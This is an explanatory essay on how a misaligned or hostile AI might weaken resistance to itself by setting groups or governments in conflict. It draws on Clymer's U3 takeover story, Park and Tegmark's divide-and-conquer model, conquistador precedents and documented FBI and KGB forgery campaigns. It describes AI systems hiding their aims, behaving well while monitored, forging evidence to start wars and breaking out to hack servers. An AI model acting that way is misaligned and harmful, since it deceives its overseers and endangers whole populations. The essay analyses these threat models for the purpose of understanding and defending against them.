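# How a hostile AI might turn people against each other, and what defences exist

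## The argument and the terms it uses

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have long asked how a computer system without a body could gain power over people. They describe routes such as breaking into other computers and sending people messages that change what they believe and do. In one version of the second route, an AI whose aims people would resist could use propaganda and deception to set groups or governments against each other, so that they never unite against it. Human governments and movements used this method on their rivals long before computers existed. Its use by an AI pursuing its own aims remains a conjecture about future systems, and most of the relevant evidence comes from human campaigns, experiments, and AI systems that people direct.

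### Terms

A psychological operation, or psyop, is a planned use of messages, true or false, to change what a target group feels, believes or does for the sender's benefit. An army that drops leaflets promising enemy soldiers food and safety if they surrender is running a psyop, even if the promise is honest. Disinformation is a narrower term for false or misleading material spread by someone who knows it is false or misleading. A man who forges a hospital memo and posts it online is spreading disinformation. If his aunt believes the memo and forwards it, she isn't spreading disinformation, even though she also helps him.

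A fake persona is an account or identity that presents an invented person as real, such as a "retired nurse from Ohio" whose posts are written by a clerk in an office on another continent. Attribution means establishing who is behind a message or campaign. Investigators attribute the nurse's account by tracing it to the clerk's office and then finding out who pays the clerk. If an AI sent the messages, investigators who have found the computer and its owner must still establish whether any person decided to send them.

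Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of people because they belong to the other political or social group. It differs from disagreement, since two neighbours may want nearly the same tax rate and one may still refuse to have the other in the house because of how he votes. *Killer Apps* (2024), a paper on AI as a slow, large-scale weapon, describes how Russian troll farms (offices whose staff post under false names) used gun control and racial conflict to polarise American voters in 2016.

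An AI agent is an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks by itself with software tools such as a browser or an email account. If someone asks it to arrange a trip, it looks up fares, fills in the booking form and writes to the hotel. A misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known toy case in which researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that usually lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level, which showed that it had learned the wrong goal even though the reward was correct.

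A "hostile AI" is any AI system that acts against people's interests, whether because its own aims conflict with theirs or because someone told it to. "Hostile" does not imply hatred here, and an "aim" is an outcome that the system's behaviour steers towards.

### The five premises

The conclusion of the argument is that an AI could weaken resistance to itself by setting people in conflict. It rests on five premises:

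1. An AI has aims that people would resist.
2. People's power to resist depends on their cooperation.
3. Messages can push groups into conflict.
4. An AI can send such messages better, or more cheaply, than people can.
5. The targets will not find the source in time.

Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI with quite ordinary goals may acquire a reason to stop people from switching it off, because a system can reach almost any goal more surely if it keeps running. The psychologist Steven Pinker objected in 2018 that human drives towards dominance come from natural selection, and that an AI would not necessarily share them. His objection counts against the idea that an AI would have human instincts, but the argument about switching off assumes only that the AI has a goal and some ability to plan. There is also recent evidence that agents do things nobody intended. During a test at OpenAI,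 the developer of ChatGPT, in the summer of 2026, agents found an unexpected way to communicate, reached the internet and hacked another company's servers for days. This does not show that they had a lasting aim such as survival. The premise about an AI's aims would be false if developers could reliably give systems the aims they intended, or if they built only systems that explain the world and pursue no goals in it, as Bengio and colleagues propose. It would also be false if people and the AI could reach a bargain that both preferred to a fight, but Bengio and colleagues expect such a bargain to last only until the AI could win a fight.

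The premise about cooperation is clearest when an AI has copied itself onto computers in many countries. Removing it requires action from the owners of those computers, the network operators and several governments. If any one of them refuses, the AI has somewhere to keep running, so a quarrel among them protects it. But the premise fails for very weak and very strong AIs. If the AI runs in one building where an operator can cut the electricity, nobody else's cooperation matters. If it can already defeat a united humanity, it gains little by dividing people. The argument therefore concerns AIs between these extremes. A takeover scenario by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer and a mathematical model of divided coalitions are both relevant to whether such AIs would benefit from division.

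The premise that messages can push groups into conflict is a stronger causal claim than it looks, because groups that fight usually have something to fight about already. The messages have to produce conflict that would otherwise have come later, been milder, or not happened at all. The premise is false if propaganda mostly reaches people who are already hostile, or follows quarrels that have other causes. *Killer Apps* credits Russian disinformation with success in the West, but the troll farms' choice of topics is evidence of what they were trying to do, not of how their posts affected voters, which is harder to measure.

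"Better, or more cheaply" makes two claims, and the argument needs only one of them to be true. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) expect AI to tailor disinformation to each reader on a scale that human writers cannot match, and to deliver some of it through chatbots that people have come to treat as friends. *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, a 2022 short story by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, offers a simple calculation that supports the claim about cheapness. One copy of an AI that writes a reply every second can keep about 3,600 people in conversation if each gets an answer once an hour. Experiments can test whether AI also changes minds better than people do. The premise would be false if AI were no more persuasive than people and writing had never been the main expense. A message also needs people to see and trust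 it, and platforms, editors and friends control much of that. Even if the premise were true, it would matter less if AI helped defenders as much as it helped senders.

Bengio and colleagues admit that concealment poses a difficulty for the AI, because some people are hard to persuade and each failed attempt may leak part of the plan. They think the AI could reduce the risk by building trust before it asks for anything, or by nudging someone who is already choosing between two actions. The premise would be false if one failed attempt alerted somebody who could act before the damage was done. The words "in time" matter because investigators who identify the source after the shooting starts have probably identified it too late, and two groups with fresh grievances may go on fighting after they learn who provoked them.

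The argument needs all five premises, so its probability is the product p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅, where each factor is the probability of a premise given the earlier ones. For illustration, if every factor is 80 per cent, the product is about 33 per cent (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so modest doubts add up quickly. But an AI that is good at propaganda is probably also good at hiding, and a sceptic who treats those abilities as unrelated will arrive at too low a figure. The product is the probability that an AI *could* turn people against each other. An AI with that ability might still find theft or bribery easier.

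### Three kinds of hostile AI

*Online Influence Campaigns* (2025) distinguishes a misaligned AI that acts independently from an aligned AI that people use for harm. The second category is worth dividing further, because using an AI as a tool is different from releasing it to act on its own.

When hostile people use AI as a tool, they choose the target and the model writes what they ask for. The premise about aims is then trivially true because the aims are human, and the campaign weakens resistance to its sponsors. Other people can arrest, threaten or negotiate with those sponsors.

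An AI ordered to do harm needs a person only at the start. In 2023 an open-source project turned GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, into an agent called ChaosGPT, with instructions that included destroying humanity. It compiled research on nuclear weapons, tried to recruit other AIs and posted on Twitter. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls such demonstrations "impotent" but warns of a more capable successor told to survive and spread. Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), treats giving an AI such orders as the simplest route to disaster. Once the method for building such a system is public, one person with the means and the wish to build it is enough. That person may be unable to call the system off, in which case arresting them or striking a deal with them would not stop it.

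When a misaligned system acts for itself, no human is directing it. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks compiled from earlier studies, includes the possibility that such a system behaves well while people monitor it and later uses persuasion or deception to obtain resources or weapons. The system also deceives its own developers. Attribution can easily go wrong in this case, because investigators look for a human culprit and may wrongly blame a rival government.

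Most of the available evidence concerns people with tools. It helps show whether messages cause conflict, what they cost, and how soon anyone traces them, and on those points it applies reasonably well to the other two kinds. It cannot show that an AI would develop aims of its own.

### Two targets

Propaganda can target millions of people or the few who make decisions for them. A hostile AI targeting the public would need to send many messages and could expect little from any one of them. Its goal would be to make people too distrustful to agree on anything, including what to do about the AI.

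A few messages may be enough to sway decision-makers if they arrive at a bad moment. Bengio and colleagues point out that in a government or company with a strong hierarchy, a rogue AI need only influence the leaders, who then influence everyone below them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) connects deception with war. Two states may fight because each believes it has a good chance of winning. In a crisis, leaders would have to judge those chances quickly, from huge streams of AI-generated data. Broad deception and propaganda, "including by third parties", could make their miscalculations worse. The third party might be another state, an armed group or a misaligned AI.

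An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, rates chief executives and ministers as vulnerable as ordinary users, even though leaders have advisers, intelligence services and direct lines to their counterparts. The expert's reason is that the methods exploit biases and fears that everyone has. This is one panellist's opinion with no measurement behind it. The stakes are clearly higher with leaders, though, because deceiving a single minister may change an outcome that deceiving a single voter would not.

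### Who has made the argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave manipulation a central place in *Superintelligence* (2014), his book about AI far more capable than any human. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter on takeover, lists "social manipulation" among six abilities that would matter most to an AI seeking control of the world. Such manipulation would help the AI escape confinement, win human support and encourage the courses of action it favours. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, the AI improves itself, prepares in secret while feigning cooperation, and acts openly only once it is strong enough. He describes the AI persuading people but says hardly anything about it dividing them. He mentions in passing that a superintelligence might hijack political processes or bias the flow of information. Elsewhere in the book he imagines a vast propaganda campaign, but its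 theme is global unity and its purpose is to get rival nations to disarm.

The guide also quotes an objection by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. A superintelligence might be cleverer than people and still not control them, just as an elephant is cleverer than a mouse but does not control it. The doubt seems fair for manipulation, because an AI may understand a crowd perfectly and still fail to influence it.

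Gwern's story gives the clearest example of an AI dividing people for its own ends. An AI nicknamed Clippy escapes from a training run and spreads to about a billion devices. When researchers begin to study the outbreak, its copies fake inflammatory posts in the researchers' own style. Employers fire people who insist they never wrote the posts, colleagues turn on one another, and anyone who suspects an organised attack seems to be making excuses. The AI then radicalises everybody it can reach and targets presidents individually, which ends in "political paranoia and terror". The man whose experiment produced Clippy neglects his work to argue online about whether the United States should intervene in Portugal. All this gives the AI time, and by the middle of the week, when a few people understand what has escaped, it is already training a stronger successor. The story includes both targets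 and all five premises, but it is fiction, and Gwern stipulates the disputed point, that the fakes work.

Hendrycks and colleagues treat persuasive AI as a form of malicious use by people. They predict that personalised falsehoods would drive the public into ideological enclaves and erode its ability to cooperate, making it harder for people to discuss the largest dangers from AI together. The argument depends on this same loss of resistance, but in their account no AI plans it.

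Bengio wrote in 2023 that a rogue AI with no robotic body could wreak havoc by manipulating human minds. The longer treatment by Bengio and colleagues explains why it would have to manipulate people. Until robots are as dexterous and as common as people, the AI would depend on people for physical work and on their industry for energy and hardware. Bengio and colleagues therefore imagine it bargaining with a dictator, swaying elections through social media, and steering politics towards more data centres and less regulation. In each case the AI gains by winning people over. The AI's dependence on people and industry even gives it a reason to avoid causing conflict, since a war might destroy the power stations and chip factories that keep it running.

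## Why an AI might gain from human conflict

An AI may have a reason to start a war, because governments that are fighting each other have fewer weapons and less attention left for dealing with it. If the AI depends on power stations and chip factories, it also has a reason to prevent wars, which could damage them. Whether the gain outweighs the damage depends mostly on how strong the AI already is and how soon people find out what it did.

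### Clymer's scenario

*How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (Clymer, 2025) tells the story of U3, a model built by a fictional company called OpenEye. U3 hides its aims from its developers, takes control of their computers and lets foreign spies steal a copy. Soon it is running in data centres in the United States, Israel, Russia and China. It also sets up companies whose employees unknowingly help it make a weapon that will cause a pandemic. U3 expects to win once it releases the weapon, but submarine crews and pilots in shelters would survive and could bomb the sites where it plans to build its own industry. So it wants the Americans and the Chinese to use up their missiles on each other first.

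It does this with false evidence. American intelligence officers collect forged signs that China will invade Taiwan within three months, while Chinese leaders receive forged signs of an American strike on their AI supply chains. They are surprised but find the news believable, because the United States really has moved more forces into the Pacific and increased munitions production. A forged order then leads an American warship to fire first. The president is also surprised, but he decides that war was probably coming anyway and asks Congress to authorise it. Within two weeks both countries have used most of their conventional long-range missiles.

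U3 aimed to cause a nuclear war, but security officials find the origins of the fighting suspicious and the conflict stays conventional. It lasts only weeks, and the two countries sign an emergency treaty against their common enemy when the pandemic begins. But they never replace the weapons they lost, so they have only a few missiles left when they later attack U3's bases.

Clymer says that the story is "not a prediction", that he doesn't expect AI to progress this fast, and that his guesses about such a scenario are "probably wildly off". The story is still useful because it specifies what the AI must be able to do. U3 can read both governments' secret intelligence and write messages inside their systems, so it succeeds more by hacking than by persuasion. An AI without that access would have to plant its evidence somewhere more public, where the supposed sender could deny it within hours.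 The 2017 hack of Qatar's state news agency is a real test of false evidence between states.

Research on the causes of war gives some support to the idea that forgeries could start one. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, describe how political scientists came to see war as a failure of bargaining that leaves every side worse off than agreements they might have reached without fighting. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, says bargaining can fail because the parties disagree about who would win or because they can't trust each other to keep a deal. U3's forgeries destroy that trust. If Chinese leaders believe that a strike is coming, they won't trust an American promise of peace, and waiting will look dangerous. The forger doesn't have to make war profitable for either country, and if it can stay out of the fighting, it avoids the losses that normally make war worse than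 a deal. But governments that want to avoid a war have weeks to reassure each other, and the false evidence has to remain convincing throughout that time.

### Park and Tegmark's model

*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) gives a mathematical model of when a divided opponent is easier to beat. It covers a political struggle between people who want to stop AI from replacing human workers and the companies and their allies who want to deploy it freely. The paper does not include a rogue AI, but the same equations can describe one if the AI is treated as the attacker and humanity as the defenders.

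Suppose that the defenders consist of m separate groups and the attackers of n. The letter s stands for the attackers' total strength divided by the defenders' total strength, where "strength" includes people, material resources, public support and morale. Each side shares its strength equally among its groups. The groups fight one battle at a time, and the odds in each battle equal the ratio of the two groups' strengths. The side that loses a battle falls back one position, though it can win the position back later. The attackers win the conflict if they get m battles ahead, and the defenders win if they get n ahead. The defenders' probability of winning is

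q = (1 − r^m) / (1 − r^(m+n)), where r = sm/n,

and when r = 1 it is q = m/(m+n). The quantity r is the strength of one attacking group divided by the strength of one defending group.

If a single AI (n = 1) is as strong as all the defenders together (s = 1), united defenders fight one battle and have a 50 per cent chance of winning. If they split in two, the AI is twice as strong as either half. The defenders then have a one-in-three chance of winning the first battle, which would defeat the AI. If they lose it, the remaining half must win the next battle to get back to the starting position. Across all possible sequences of battles, the defenders' chance of winning is q = 3/7, or 43 per cent. With four groups it falls to 25 per cent.

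The formula gives these probabilities of a defenders' victory against one united attacker:

| Attacker's strength relative to all defenders (s) | 1 group | 2 groups | 4 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 97% | 98% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 67% | 48% | 10% |
| 1 | 50% | 43% | 25% | 5% |
| 2 | 33% | 24% | 12% | 2.5% |

The defenders do better if they split in two against an AI with a tenth of their strength, because each half is still five times as strong as the AI and losing one battle no longer defeats them all. Division helps a single attacker only when r is greater than 1, meaning the attacker is stronger than each group it faces. An AI half as strong as humanity neither gains nor loses by splitting people in two, and one with a tenth of humanity's strength would have to split them into more than ten groups to gain. Park and Tegmark prove more generally that if s is large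 enough, the defenders do best when they are completely united, and their chances fall towards zero as they split into more and more groups.

Division mainly helps a strong attacker. A weaker one could still gain by splitting its opponents into small enough groups. This may be easier than it sounds, because humanity is already divided into about 200 states, and an AI might only have to stop them from uniting.

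The model assumes that battles come in sequence, so a government that sees its neighbour falling cannot join the fight before its own turn. This may make division look more useful to the attacker than it is. The model also gives luck a fixed weight. In a more general version, Park and Tegmark let the weaker side win more often. If luck decides everything, each battle is a coin toss, and splitting from one group into two *raises* the defenders' chances from 50 to 67 per cent. Division therefore suits an attacker who can count on beating each group it meets.

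The model also assumes that the defenders' total strength stays the same however many groups they form, so infighting doesn't weaken them. This makes division look less useful to the AI than it might be. In Clymer's story, weakening people is the whole purpose of the war. Suppose that the United States and China together start out as strong as the AI, and that a war destroys half the strength of each. The AI is now twice as strong as both combined, so s = 2. While they remain divided, their chance of winning is 24 per cent. Making peace raises it to only 33 per cent, compared with the original 50. If the war also destroys half of the AI's strength, however, s returns to 1 and peace restores their chance to 50 per cent. The AI gains from such a war only if it loses a smaller share of its strength than people do.

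The model also leaves out time, although a growing AI may gain most from delay. If its strength rises from half of humanity's to equal while governments argue, a united defence's chance of success falls from 67 to 50 per cent without any fighting.

Park and Tegmark support their model with military history. In 1796 Napoleon, with 38,000 troops against 52,000 Piedmontese and Austrians, separated the two armies and beat one after the other. In North Africa, 36,000 British troops routed 150,000 Italians whose camps were too far apart to help each other. These cases show that scattered forces are easier to beat, but not that an enemy can talk allies into fighting each other, because distance and manoeuvre separated the losing armies. Keep America Beautiful, an anti-litter charity founded by packaging companies, is a closer example of allies being turned against each other. Park and Tegmark argue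 that its campaigns divided environmentalists who wanted to pick up rubbish from those who wanted less packaging, but they don't measure how large the effect was.

The paper's explanation of why people fail to unite may be more relevant to propaganda than its account of battles. Each member of the coalition must give something up to form a more united front, and any member can veto it. When two groups face one equally strong attacker, unity raises their chance of victory from 43 to 50 per cent, a gain of about seven percentage points. A self-interested member will therefore agree only if victory is worth more than fourteen times what they give up. If this member wrongly believes that the attacker is 100 times as strong, the expected gain shrinks to about half a percentage point, and victory must be worth about 200 times what they give up. A member who believes that the attacker has a tenth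 of the defenders' strength will conclude that unity does harm.

Park and Tegmark call these errors defeatism and complacency. They add short-sightedness, underestimating the harm of defeat, and expecting to benefit personally if the other side wins. A hostile AI could therefore prevent cooperation without stirring up hatred, perhaps just by convincing some people that resistance is hopeless and others that there is no threat.

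### The conquest analogy

Clymer compares the two warring powers to native peoples whom the conquistadors "turned against each other before conquering them decisively". In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had already used three conquests to argue that a small force with a modest advantage can sometimes take over a large region. He warned readers that he was not a historian and that such cases prove nothing about AI.

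Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. By the final assault on Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies. The Spanish later broke their treaties with those allies and ruled the whole region. Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually commanded about a thousand Portuguese, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, again with local allies. Kokotajlo thinks better weapons explain only part of these conquests and that the invaders were also shrewder diplomats, probably because they had done this sort of thing before.

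A commenter replied that disease was the main cause of the conquests in the Americas. Smallpox killed much of the population, including many leaders, whereas African societies with immunity held out against Europeans until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo first added a caveat that such conquests might need "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew it after reading three long histories. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he reported that his overall opinion hadn't changed. Afonso is his best evidence on this point, since plague played no part in the Portuguese victories. But Afonso wanted ports rather than whole empires, which makes his success a weaker precedent for taking over the world.

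Historians of Mexico also question who was using whom. In *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the archaeologist David Carballo rejects the story that 500 Spaniards toppled an empire by themselves. The Tlaxcalans, Cortés's most important allies, had resisted the Aztecs for decades before he arrived, so nobody had to turn them against Tenochtitlan. They saw a chance to shift the balance of power in their favour.

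In *Xicotencatl*, Hassig finds two factions competing for control of Tlaxcala. The Tlaxcalans fought Cortés at first and were winning. They had killed nearly a fifth of his men, but their own losses were heavy, and they had noticed that a few Spaniards with guns and horses could break up an enemy formation, which would be very useful against the Aztecs. The ruler Maxixcatl wanted an alliance. His rival, the general Xicotencatl the Younger, wanted to keep fighting, in Hassig's view largely because a victory would have strengthened his position at home. Maxixcatl's side won, and the Tlaxcalans allied with Cortés.

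Soon afterwards the Spaniards massacred the nobles of Cholula, a city that had recently switched sides from Tlaxcala to the Aztecs. Cholula wasn't on the road to Tenochtitlan, and Hassig thinks the Tlaxcalans probably sent Cortés there. The massacre removed a nearby enemy of Tlaxcala and committed the Spaniards to war with the Aztecs. It also helped Maxixcatl, whose family had ties to the city. On this account, the Tlaxcalans manipulated Cortés at least as much as he manipulated them.

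Native leaders misjudged what would follow. Carballo explains that a victorious city in central Mexico normally demanded taxes and left local rulers in place, whereas Spain was beginning to impose direct rule. Hassig writes that native leaders treated the Spaniards as part of their older struggles and discovered "only too late" that Cortés had other concerns.

This history weakens Clymer's comparison, because Cortés openly joined quarrels that already existed, while U3 secretly starts a war. But it may strengthen the broader worry about AI. A newcomer may not need to create hatreds if each side sees a use for the newcomer, and a government that thinks of an AI mainly as a weapon against a rival government is making something like the Tlaxcalans' mistake. In Clymer's story, other AI systems warn that U3 is dangerous, and American officials ignore them because they want to stay ahead of China.

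Still, the Tlaxcalans were choosing between an old enemy and a stranger they had known for only weeks. Governments can test an AI for years before relying on it, though those tests can mislead them.

### Reasons for an AI to keep the peace

War could easily destroy things that the AI needs, which is a strong reason not to provoke a major one. In Clymer's story, missiles hit data centres in China where U3 itself is running. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, so a war there could cut off the supply to an AI that wants more of them. Clymer deals with this problem by having U3 hide batteries, computer hardware and machinery on every major continent beforehand, and recruit people to work there. One reader replied beneath the story that the surviving 3 per cent of humanity couldn't keep the necessary industry going, which seems a fair doubt, at least until robots can do the work.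 A diplomatic failure carries little of this risk. If governments are discussing joint inspections of data centres, an AI that wants to avoid inspection gains from a quarrel that ends the talks, and its power supply stays intact.

Discovery might also unite people against a common enemy. Park and Tegmark's model supports this objection, because people who see how serious a threat is have more reason to make the sacrifices that unity requires. The reader who doubted that the survivors could keep industry going also predicted that an enraged public would destroy the AI. In the story the United States and China do unite, but only after they have fired most of their missiles. U3 also lays a false trail that blames an outside hacker, in case OpenEye catches it. So discovery protects people only if it comes early and they identify the right culprit. It is still a serious risk for the AI, since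 a failed attempt could turn a vague suspicion into an alliance against it.

An AI may gain power more easily by being useful. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay about AI and political power, suggests that an AI could help several ambitious people try to take over a country and give more support to whichever of them made progress. The heads of AI companies might be its first targets, because they are already inclined to believe their systems are good. Kokotajlo imagines people with AI advisers defeating people without them, until the AIs are in charge. A commenter on the essay describes a quieter version, in which the AI convinces everyone it is safe, speeds up robot production, and takes over when it no longer needs human workers.

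This looks like the better plan for a patient AI, since people would willingly give it resources. U3 follows it for most of Clymer's story and turns to violence only because it can't wait while rival AIs grow stronger. The choice may therefore depend on how much time the AI thinks it has. The two plans also overlap, because an AI that makes itself indispensable to one side of a rivalry gives that side a reason to protect it from the other.

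The essay begins with a friend's objection that societies adapt. A hacker can suddenly take over a computer with a security flaw, but people in a society notice strange events and push back. They also compete for power so fiercely that easy ways of gaining it should already be taken. The essay replies that Lenin and Hitler took over states anyway. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his opportunity, and an AI could wait for one too. This argument relies heavily on people who succeeded. The essay admits that most people with such ambitions fail, and it suggests that an AI could back many candidates at once, although each extra candidate is another person who might reveal the plan.

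A commenter adds that evolution has shaped human minds for persuasion far more than for mathematics, so an AI may take longer to surpass people at persuading than at proving theorems. Adaptation probably defends well against a long campaign aimed at the public, because people have time to recognise the method and warn each other, but it helps much less against a single forged order that reaches a ship's captain during a crisis.

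## Forged letters in the United States, 1968 to 1984

The forged warnings in Clymer's story are fictional, but two intelligence services tried something similar by post. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) wrote anonymous letters to provoke armed Black groups in American cities into fighting each other. The KGB, the Soviet Union's main intelligence service, sent letters in the name of the Ku Klux Klan to frighten African and Asian athletes away from the 1984 Olympic Games. The forgers' aims are unusually well documented, because the FBI's own memoranda became public and someone who worked on the Olympic letters was secretly informing the FBI. The letters' effects are harder to establish.

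### The FBI and the Black Panthers

In August 1967 the FBI began a covert programme to disrupt what it called "Black Nationalist Hate Groups". The programme was part of COINTELPRO, the Bureau's secret operations against American political organisations. The Church Committee, a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies, set out the evidence in *The FBI’s Covert Action Program to Destroy the Black Panther Party* (1976). One stated aim of the programme was to prevent violence, but the first on its list was to stop militant groups from forming a coalition. A hostile AI would similarly want to stop people in general from uniting.

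The Black Panther Party, an armed revolutionary party based in Oakland, California, was not among the original targets. In September 1968 the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, called it the greatest threat to the country's internal security. The FBI eventually authorised 233 actions against the Panthers, about four-fifths of the programme's total.

The Black Panthers already had an enemy in the US Organization, a rival Black nationalist group led by Ron Karenga in Los Angeles. By early November 1968 the FBI had reports that Karenga's followers planned to assassinate the Panther leader Eldridge Cleaver at a rally, and that some Panthers had decided to kill a man they took for an infiltrator. On 25 November FBI director J. Edgar Hoover told fourteen field offices that the groups were in a state of "gang warfare" and asked for "imaginative and hard-hitting" ways to exploit it.

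On 17 January 1969 members of the US Organization killed two Panthers, Carter and Huggins, after a meeting at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The cartoons that the Committee describes could not have caused these deaths, because the first went out about six weeks later, in early March. The FBI's San Diego field office had drawn it to look like the US Organization's work and to suggest that its members thought the Panthers useless and corrupt. It went to five Panthers and two underground newspapers, and the FBI heard that most Panthers believed their rivals had sent it.

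The best evidence that the cartoons mattered is what happened next in San Diego. On 21 March the two groups met, and the local Panther leader said that his members would hold no grudge over the UCLA killings. The field office learned of this on 27 March and asked headquarters the same day for permission to send three more cartoons. It mailed them about a week later, shortly after hearing that the groups were still trying to talk out their differences. On 4 April the Panthers chased US Organization members out of a park, and members of that group broke into a Panther class and roughed up a woman. The head of the field office credited the cartoons, which an informant had told him were "really shaking up the BPP".

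By the Committee's dates, however, the new cartoons were mailed at most a day or two before the fight. If a cartoon helped cause the fight, it was more likely the one from March. The office had also proposed the cartoons, so it had an obvious motive for reporting that they worked.

Members of the US Organization killed two more Panthers that year, John Savage in May and Sylvester Bell in August. After Bell's death the San Diego office considered another cartoon to keep the quarrel going. It reported the shootings and beatings in the city with pride, but conceded that it could credit "no specific counterintelligence action" with the overall situation. In May 1970 the Los Angeles office complained that local Panthers were too frightened of the US Organization to be easily provoked. It planned to give Karenga's people tips, which could have been entirely true, about when and where the Panthers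 would be, and so "grant nature the opportunity to take her due course".

The FBI tried the same thing in Chicago with the Blackstone Rangers, a heavily armed street gang. In December 1968 the gang's leader, Jeff Fort, was discussing an alliance with the Panther Fred Hampton, who told him that they couldn't let "the man" keep the two groups apart. Neither man would join the other's organisation, and by the end of the month each had given the other a day to change his mind. In January the Chicago office drafted a letter from an invented well-wisher warning Fort that the Panthers planned to have him killed, in the hope that he would retaliate. The office considered sending the Panthers a similar warning about the Rangers but decided against it, mainly because it thought the Panthers were less likely to start shooting. Hoover approved the letter to Fort on 30 January, after the alliance had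 failed. The Committee found no evidence linking the letter to later clashes.

The Committee considered it established "beyond doubt" that high FBI officials wanted violent confrontations and condoned tactics meant to produce them. A senior FBI official had testified that none of the Bureau's programmes contemplated violence, but the memoranda contradict this. The Committee could not trace any particular act of violence to a particular FBI effort, because the Panthers often lived among violent people anyway. The San Diego cartoons may well have helped to break a truce, though nobody can say whether it would have lasted without them.

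The effect is easier to trace in a quarrel inside the party. In 1970 Cleaver was living in Algeria while Huey Newton, the party's other main leader, was in prison in California. The FBI sent Cleaver an anonymous letter saying that leaders in California were undermining him. He assumed it came from Connie Matthews, the party's representative in Scandinavia, and expelled three of the party's international representatives. The FBI then forged a letter from Matthews to the party's chief of staff in Oakland and ordered it posted in Paris just after she had passed through.

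The trick nearly failed in May, when senior Panthers compared the two letters and some of them suspected the FBI or the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). Others suspected fellow Panthers in Paris, and the FBI later reported that suspicion had settled on the party's members in Europe. The Panthers still ended up distrusting each other, even though some of them had suspected the right culprit.

### The Klan letters

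The United States and 64 other countries boycotted the 1980 Moscow Olympics. In May 1984 the Soviet Union announced that it would stay away from the Los Angeles Games, claiming that its athletes wouldn't be safe there. In early July, Olympic committees in Africa and Asia began receiving letters signed by the Ku Klux Klan, the American white supremacist movement, which threatened to shoot or hang their athletes. *Alleged KKK Death Threats to Third World Olympic Athletes* (1984), a classified CIA memorandum of 17 July, named eleven recipients, including Zimbabwe, Senegal, Malaysia and China. CIA analysts believed that the Soviet Union wanted to support its story about safety, keep other countries away and discredit the United States.

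The Klan was in one respect a clever choice of false sender, because when it denied writing the letters, an official in Harare had no reason to believe it. But CIA analysts noticed grammar that no native speaker would use and a misplaced hyphen in the Klan's name. The letters were correctly addressed, down to post office box numbers that the Klan would have struggled to find. None went to the pro-Soviet countries that were already boycotting the Games. According to Sports Illustrated's *Past Interference* (2020), the postmarks came from two of the few counties where Soviet citizens were allowed to live.

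Within days, on 11 July, the State Department said that the letters bore "all the hallmarks of a disinformation campaign" (The Christian Science Monitor, *News In Brief*), but it didn't accuse Moscow. Proof came from the FBI's source in the KGB, who had helped to produce the letters. *Deception, Disinformation, and Strategic Communications* (Schoen and Lamb, 2012) explains that revealing this might have led to the source's death, so officials had to find a way to state their conclusion without the evidence. Meanwhile, Anita DeFrantz, a vice president of the Los Angeles organising committee, telephoned African sports officials to promise that their athletes would be safe. The government also let the organisers tell recipients that the letters were fakes.

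The attorney general, William French Smith, publicly blamed the KGB on 6 August, more than a week into the Games. Barbash (1984), in *U.S. Ties 'Klan' Olympic Hate Mail to KGB*, reported that the count had by then risen to 20 countries. Smith withheld the details partly because they might help the forgers improve, and he had reason to worry. According to a press article, *KGB's Attempt at Political Forgery*, reporters pointed out that real Klan groups use longer names, such as "Invisible Empire of the Ku Klux Klan". TASS, the Soviet state news agency, then promptly reported that the letters carried a signature of that kind.

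Smith said that none of the countries had given in. Some African teams did stay away, although Schoen and Lamb write that no African country withdrew. Ethiopia and Angola stayed away in solidarity with the Soviet Union, and neither had received a letter when the CIA made its list. Libya called its team home after the American government refused entry to three journalists travelling with it. So no letter is known to have kept a team at home. Exposure probably helped, but the organisers had also promised the committees protection, and the committees wanted to compete. Some or all of them might have come without any warning from Washington.

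### How the FBI's letters came to light

The Panthers had nobody comparable to warn them, since the FBI, which would normally investigate death threats, was writing them. In 1970 FBI headquarters rejected one letter, supposedly from a hired killer, because it might break the federal law on extortion. The post office or the FBI would then have had to investigate, and the FBI feared embarrassment.

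A burglary exposed the programme. On 8 March 1971 a few antiwar activists calling themselves the Citizens' Commission to Investigate the FBI broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania. They took more than 1,000 documents, according to WHYY's *How to break into the FBI*, and sent files to journalists at the Washington Post. The FBI never caught them. Only one of the documents contained the word COINTELPRO, and Today in Civil Liberties History's *Activists Raid FBI Office in Media, PA* notes that nobody knew what it meant. The burglary gave reporters a lead, but the Senate inquiry did not begin until January 1975. The US Organization had killed the four Panthers long before the Church Committee published its account of the Panther letters in April 1976, more than seven years after Hoover approved the letter to Fort.

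### The Working Group and the AIDS story

The American government created a standing committee in 1981 to deal with Soviet forgeries. It was called the Active Measures Working Group, after the Soviet term for covert influence operations. The group was part-time and had no budget. The State Department led it, and its members came from the CIA, the FBI, the Defense Department and the agency that ran American information offices abroad.

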